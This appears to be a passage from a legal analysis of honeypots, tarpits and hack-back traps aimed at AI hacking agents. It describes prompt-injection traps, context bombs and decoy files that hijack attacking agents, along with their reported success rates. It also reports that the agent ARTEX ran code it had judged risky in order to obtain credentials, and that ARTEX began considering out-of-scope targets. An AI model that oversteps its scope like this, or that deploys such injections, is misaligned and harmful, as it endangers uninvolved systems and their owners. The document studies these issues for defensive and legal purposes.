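| Running code on the attacker's machine | Illegal without authorization | Illegal without authorization | Generally illegal, with national differences |

### Watching

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of other people's communications, but three exceptions cover most honeypots. A party to a communication may record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A honeypot's operator is arguably a party to whatever an intruder sends it. A company that provides a communication service may monitor it to protect its property. Since 2001, government investigators have also been able to monitor a trespasser on a computer if the computer's owner gives permission.

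The first exception is weaker when an intruder uses the honeypot to talk to other people, because the operator is then listening to someone else's conversation. Some states also require the consent of every party.

Operators often display a notice that the system records its users, so that anyone who continues has arguably consented to being recorded. Unlike a scripted bot, an LLM agent can understand the notice, but no court has decided whether the agent's reading it counts as consent by the person who launched the agent. Defenders can argue that it does, because most US states already let software make binding contracts on behalf of its user.

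In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes interception an offense but exempts people who have the right to control the private system. Data protection law is the more practical constraint in both the UK and the EU. The EU's top court held in *Breyer* (2016) that a visitor's IP address can be personal data if the website has a legal way to identify the visitor. EU law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to record such data, but operators must still limit what they collect and how long they keep it. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations that record data to prevent crime no longer have to weigh that purpose against the interests of the person recorded.

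### Misleading, and the question of entrapment

These laws generally don't forbid a server's owner from lying to an intruder. A fake file sits on the defender's own system, and leaving it there doesn't give the defender access to anyone else's.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of bots that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The act exempts systems that the law authorizes to detect or prevent crime, but it is unclear whether a private scambaiting bot qualifies.

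Entrapment is seldom an issue for private honeypots because, in US law, it is a defense for people who were induced by the government to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent 26 months sending a man mailings to tempt him into buying illegal material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government could not prove that he was disposed to buy it before the agents first contacted him. A company that runs a honeypot for its own purposes is not acting for the government, but it could be if it runs one at the request of the police.

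British courts can halt a prosecution when the state has created the crime. In *Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords accepted that police may give a suspect an ordinary opportunity to break the law. A court would halt a prosecution over a private party's conduct only if it were very serious misconduct.

Even a police honeypot would rarely entrap the operator of an intruding agent, because the operator had already told the agent to break in. Someone whose agent entered a police honeypot during a legitimate task would have the simpler defense that they never intended unauthorized access.

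### Wasting resources

A tarpit only answers connections that the attacker opens, and the attacker can disconnect at any time. The CFAA defines damage as impairing data, a program or a system, and a larger token bill does not obviously impair any of these. California's Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of a related civil claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Intel lost its case against a former employee whose mass emails took up its staff's time but did not harm its computers.

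In the British case *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent a former employer about five million emails. He argued that anyone who runs a mail server consents to receiving email, but the High Court held that this consent does not cover messages meant to disrupt the server. A tarpit is easier to defend because the attacker requested the reply, but the reasoning in *Lennon* could apply to a reply designed to crash the attacker's software. The EU directive only requires countries to punish serious interference, which an ordinary tarpit is unlikely to cause.

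The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes companies to monitor their own systems and take defensive measures there, but excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system or provide unauthorized access to it. Slowing an attacker seems to fit within this authority, but it is unclear whether running up a very large bill for the attacker would count as substantial harm. The act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it through temporary extensions, so a company that relies on it has to check whether it is still in force.

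### Planting instructions

The legal risk of a prompt injection depends largely on the instructions it contains. Palisade's request to run a made-up command on the honeypot affects only the defender's machine. Mantis's tarpit wastes the agent's tokens but leaves it able to read and act normally.

A context bomb, text that makes the attacker's model refuse to continue, is a harder case. The Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorized acts intended to impair a program's operation, even temporarily, and stopping an attack program closely fits that description. The defender could reply that the text stayed on the defender's server until the agent fetched it, and that the model's developer had trained it to refuse. Both arguments are reasonable, but no precedent supports either.

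There may never be many precedents, because a criminal who sued would have to come forward and admit to the attack. A more likely plaintiff is an innocent company whose agent read the text, or whose hijacked machine the attacker was using.

### Running code on the attacker's machine

These laws were meant to prevent people from running code on someone else's computer without authorization, and none has an exception for self-defense. Three groups of researchers have nonetheless built traps that run code on an attacker's computer. Their published tests did not break these laws because the researchers controlled the target machines.

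Mantis has an active mode that uses prompt injection to make an attacking agent give the defender remote control of the machine it runs on. Pasquini and colleagues gained working control in 148 of 150 runs with the file-server decoy and in about 90% of runs with the web decoy. They suggested that a defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine, or use it to enter the rest of the attacker's network. Seizing the machine or entering the network would go well beyond stopping an attack. Their test machines had no general internet access, and they acknowledged that legal and ethical concerns limit the active mode's use. The Stack, a technology news site, advised readers to consult a lawyer before deploying Mantis.

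*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injection of this kind now mostly fails, and presents a replacement that contains no instructions to the model. The honeypot offers a file that seems necessary for the attack, and the agent itself decides to download and run it. The open-source defense BlackSea builds on this technique. The tests covered ten attack tools, six models and three honeypots, with one run per combination.

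ArtexPot, a honeypot from the San Francisco company NebuSec, targets the AI hacking tool ARTEX. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that NebuSec's code ran inside ARTEX's container, the partly isolated environment where the tool works. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that NebuSec counted a run as a success only if the trap completed four tasks using code written after the connection opened.

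| Trap | Runs in which the defender's code ran | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis, active mode, file-server decoy (2024) | 148 of 150 | Three agents on two models from 2024 |
| The technique behind BlackSea (June 2026) | 176 of 180 | Ten tools, rebuilt in a common framework, on six models |
| ArtexPot, first six traps (November 2026) | 33 of 36 | ARTEX on two models |
| ArtexPot, seventh trap (November 2026) | 8 of 8 | ARTEX, reported separately |

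In the BlackSea tests, every agent that began the attack ran the file, and the four failures came from models that refused to begin. These rates are high, but the researchers chose the scenarios, and the figures do not measure how often real attackers would fall for the traps. In NebuSec's tests, ARTEX ran none of eight planted prompt injections, which supports Pasquini and Bazyli's view that plain instructions no longer work well.

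NebuSec did not show that its code could escape the container and reach the underlying machine. This matters less legally than technically, because a container is still part of somebody's computer. ARTEX's container also held the operator's model key, database credentials and console signing key, so a defender inside it could have taken control of much more than the container. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* reports that in 10 of the 12 tools examined, a defender who got that far could also compromise the operator's machine.

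NebuSec's *ArtexPot* page advertises "honeypots that hack the hacking agent back", but also says the project is only for research and warns that unauthorized hack-back is illegal in many jurisdictions. NebuSec designed a public version to collect basic information and then disconnect, which reduces the potential harm but probably does not make the access legal. The CFAA prohibits obtaining information through intentional unauthorized access even if no damage results, and the Computer Misuse Act does not require damage either. The EU directive is somewhat narrower, because its access offense requires the intruder to get past a security measure, and countries need not punish minor cases. A defender might argue that ARTEX had no security measure to get past, though national laws may be stricter.

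*Say Shibboleth*, which shares an author with both Mantis and BlackSea, concludes that neither Mantis's active mode nor BlackSea is generally applicable, because both can count as hack-back. The paper's own traps keep the defender's code on the defender's systems.

Publishing such tools carries a separate risk. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offense to supply a tool believing it is likely to be used for computer crime, while the EU directive requires intent that it be used that way. A research release with a clear warning is probably safe under the EU rule, but less certainly so under the British one. Publication also helps attackers fix their software. *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* (葉, 2026) reports a NebuSec spokesperson's reply that secrecy is not a lasting defense.

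### If the agent chooses to run the file

NebuSec says that in three of its seven traps, ARTEX identified the risk and ran the code anyway to get the credentials. One could argue that the defender is not to blame, because the operator launched the agent, let it run any code it found and kept valuable keys within its reach. The defender only left a file on a private server, where it would have done nothing if the agent had not taken it.

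The argument that attackers authorize a defender's access by choosing to run the defender's file would probably fail in court. Under the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act, liability depends on whether someone entitled to authorize that access did so. Running a file does not mean consenting to whatever its author has hidden in it. Courts convict people who send disguised email attachments even though the recipients chose to open them.

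The defender may also strongly influence the agent's choice. The Hacker News reports that in a test by the Danish security company Baldur, ARTEX first refused to run a planted script because it was unsafe, and ran it only after Baldur's server misled it. In the BlackSea tests, the agents inspected the file and still ran it, so they had not knowingly accepted the danger. If the agent was running on a hijacked machine, neither it nor its operator could consent for the machine's owner.

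In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The gun injured a man who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars. His choice to open the door did not excuse the couple for setting the trap. The comparison to honeypots is imperfect because the court was concerned with serious physical injury. Banks, for instance, can put dye packs in cash that robbers take, though a dye pack only marks the money and the robber and does not let the bank into the robber's house.

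Some proposals try to limit defenders to passive measures, like a dye pack hidden in stolen cash. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) recommends that defenders avoid actively exploiting unknown outside systems, and that hidden code run only after it detects that it is in a foreign environment. Calling this passive does not settle whether it is legal, because the defender still intends the code to run on someone else's computer.

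A defender who wrote the code, hid it and hoped an agent would run it is responsible for what it does, at least morally and probably legally, even though the operator is guilty of the break-in. No one knows yet how a court would treat an agent that noted the danger and ran the code anyway.

### When an attacker uses the honeypot against others

An intruder can also use a honeypot to attack someone else, as attackers tried to do through Zenity's decoy AI servers. The victim might then sue the honeypot's owner for negligence. No reported judgment seems to deal with such a claim, so its chances of success are hard to estimate.

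In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighboring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect the fire. But Lord Goff thought an owner could be liable for creating a danger that trespassers might foreseeably set off, and the owner of a honeypot expects trespassers.

Intruders are most likely to use a honeypot to attack other systems when it is a high-interaction one, which gives them a real machine. Limiting outgoing traffic is the obvious precaution, though attackers can use the limit to recognize a honeypot. Owners also need a plan for illegal material that intruders leave behind, because keeping some of it, such as images of child abuse, could be a crime even if it is kept for research.

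### Attempts to change the law

US lawmakers have tried to legalize some hack-back. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have protected companies from prosecution under the CFAA for entering an attacker's machine to identify the attacker, disrupt an ongoing attack or monitor the attacker's activity. Companies would have had to notify the FBI first. They could not have destroyed other people's data, and anyone they harmed could still have sued. Neither version reached a vote in the House.

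A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 goes further and would let the president commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, through letters of marque like those that once allowed private ships to seize enemy vessels. It has not become law either. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but only Congress can amend the CFAA.

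In December 2025, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. The defense would address a long-standing complaint about the Computer Misuse Act but would not cover hack-back.

Japan has given the power to the state instead. Its parliament passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025 that takes effect in stages by 2027. The government may analyze technical data from cross-border internet traffic. The police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, may enter and disable servers used in attacks, normally after an independent commission approves. The law does not give private companies the same right, so a Japanese company that ran ArtexPot against a real attacker could not rely on it.

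### Harm to third parties

Attackers often work from hijacked computers, so a counterattack may hit another victim. A defender who sees only an internet address would not know if the machine belonged to a hospital. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* reports that, in all 12 tools, whoever controlled the agent's environment could also use that control against unrelated targets, so a careless or malicious defender could do a lot of damage.

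Cutting a criminal off from a hijacked machine sometimes helps its owner, but the defender cannot tell what else the machine does or what a change might break. The FBI obtained a court's permission before it deleted attackers' access tools from hundreds of US servers in 2021. When a company acts alone, no court reviews its decision. The company can instead report the machine's address to the hosting provider or ask a court for an order, although both take longer than an attack by ARTEX.

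### Honest agents caught by bait

Traps can also catch legitimate agents, such as the one that used Ghifiardi's canary key. Authorized security tests are a particular problem because the agent may reach systems outside the test's scope. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes how a company's old internet records may still lead to an address that now belongs to another company. An agent that tests everything under the first company's name can then attack the second unintentionally. In Baldur's tests, ARTEX quickly began considering companies that resembled its target but were out of scope.

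Mantis acts only after an agent has exploited a decoy. This protects ordinary visitors but not security testers, whose job is to exploit weaknesses. The 12 tools in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* were all made for security testing, so identifying the tool doesn't establish whether its user is a criminal or a hired professional. Mistakenly blocking a tester for 15 minutes is annoying, but a takeover could expose the confidential data of all the tester's clients.

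### Deceiving people who were forced to scam

Gressel and colleagues found that many workers in scam compounds are victims of trafficking, which makes lying to them harder to justify than lying to willing scammers. The UN's human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia may have been forced to run online scams. If a fake victim wastes a worker's week, the worker may miss a quota and suffer for it, while the boss loses only some revenue.

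Baiting can harm workers who are forced to run scams, but they would otherwise spend the same hours robbing someone, and refusing to disrupt forced scams would protect the business that depends on forced labor. This argument is persuasive, but it supports some kinds of baiting better than others. Obtaining a mule account and reporting it to a bank hurts the organization directly, and a bot can end the conversation once it has the account. Humiliating the worker or prolonging the conversation for entertainment does no further damage to the organization. The trials of baiting bots measured replies and disclosed accounts but not what happened to the workers, so the extent of the harm to them is unknown.

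### The privacy of recorded intruders

Someone who breaks into a server has a weak claim to privacy there. US law defines a computer trespasser as having no reasonable expectation of privacy in communications with the computer. People whose data the intruder brings along, such as customers in a stolen database or a relative mentioned in a private chat, have a stronger claim. LLM agents may make this problem worse, because the context they send to a decoy model server can include data taken from earlier victims.

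Researchers need some honeypot records to study attackers, and these records are valuable because good data on AI attacks is scarce. Researchers can usually remove names and credentials before sharing the records, and delete the originals after a set period. Victims whose stolen passwords turn up in a honeypot would also benefit from being told, which is a reason to check the data before deleting it.

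### Escalation

A company that counterattacks may misidentify its target. According to David, Microsoft says that both state-sponsored groups and financially motivated criminals use ARTEX. A trap that runs code on every copy of ARTEX could therefore give a private company access to a foreign intelligence agency's system, and that agency could retaliate against the company or others. 葉 reports that Guy Amir, the head of Vision Security, also warned that hijacking an attacker's machine could cause legal disputes in some countries.

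Supporters of hack-back can answer that attackers are already escalating and currently lose almost nothing when they hit a decoy. An attacker who might lose a machine and all the keys on it has more reason to be careful, so fewer decoys would be enough to deter them.

Counterattacks will gain defenders much only while attackers use badly protected tools. Pasquini and colleagues published a design for attack tools that keeps all keys outside the agent's working environment, on the assumption that this environment will be compromised. Legitimate testers should adopt the design, and criminals can too. A counterattack on such a tool would give the defender access only to a disposable container with no keys in it, at the same legal risk.
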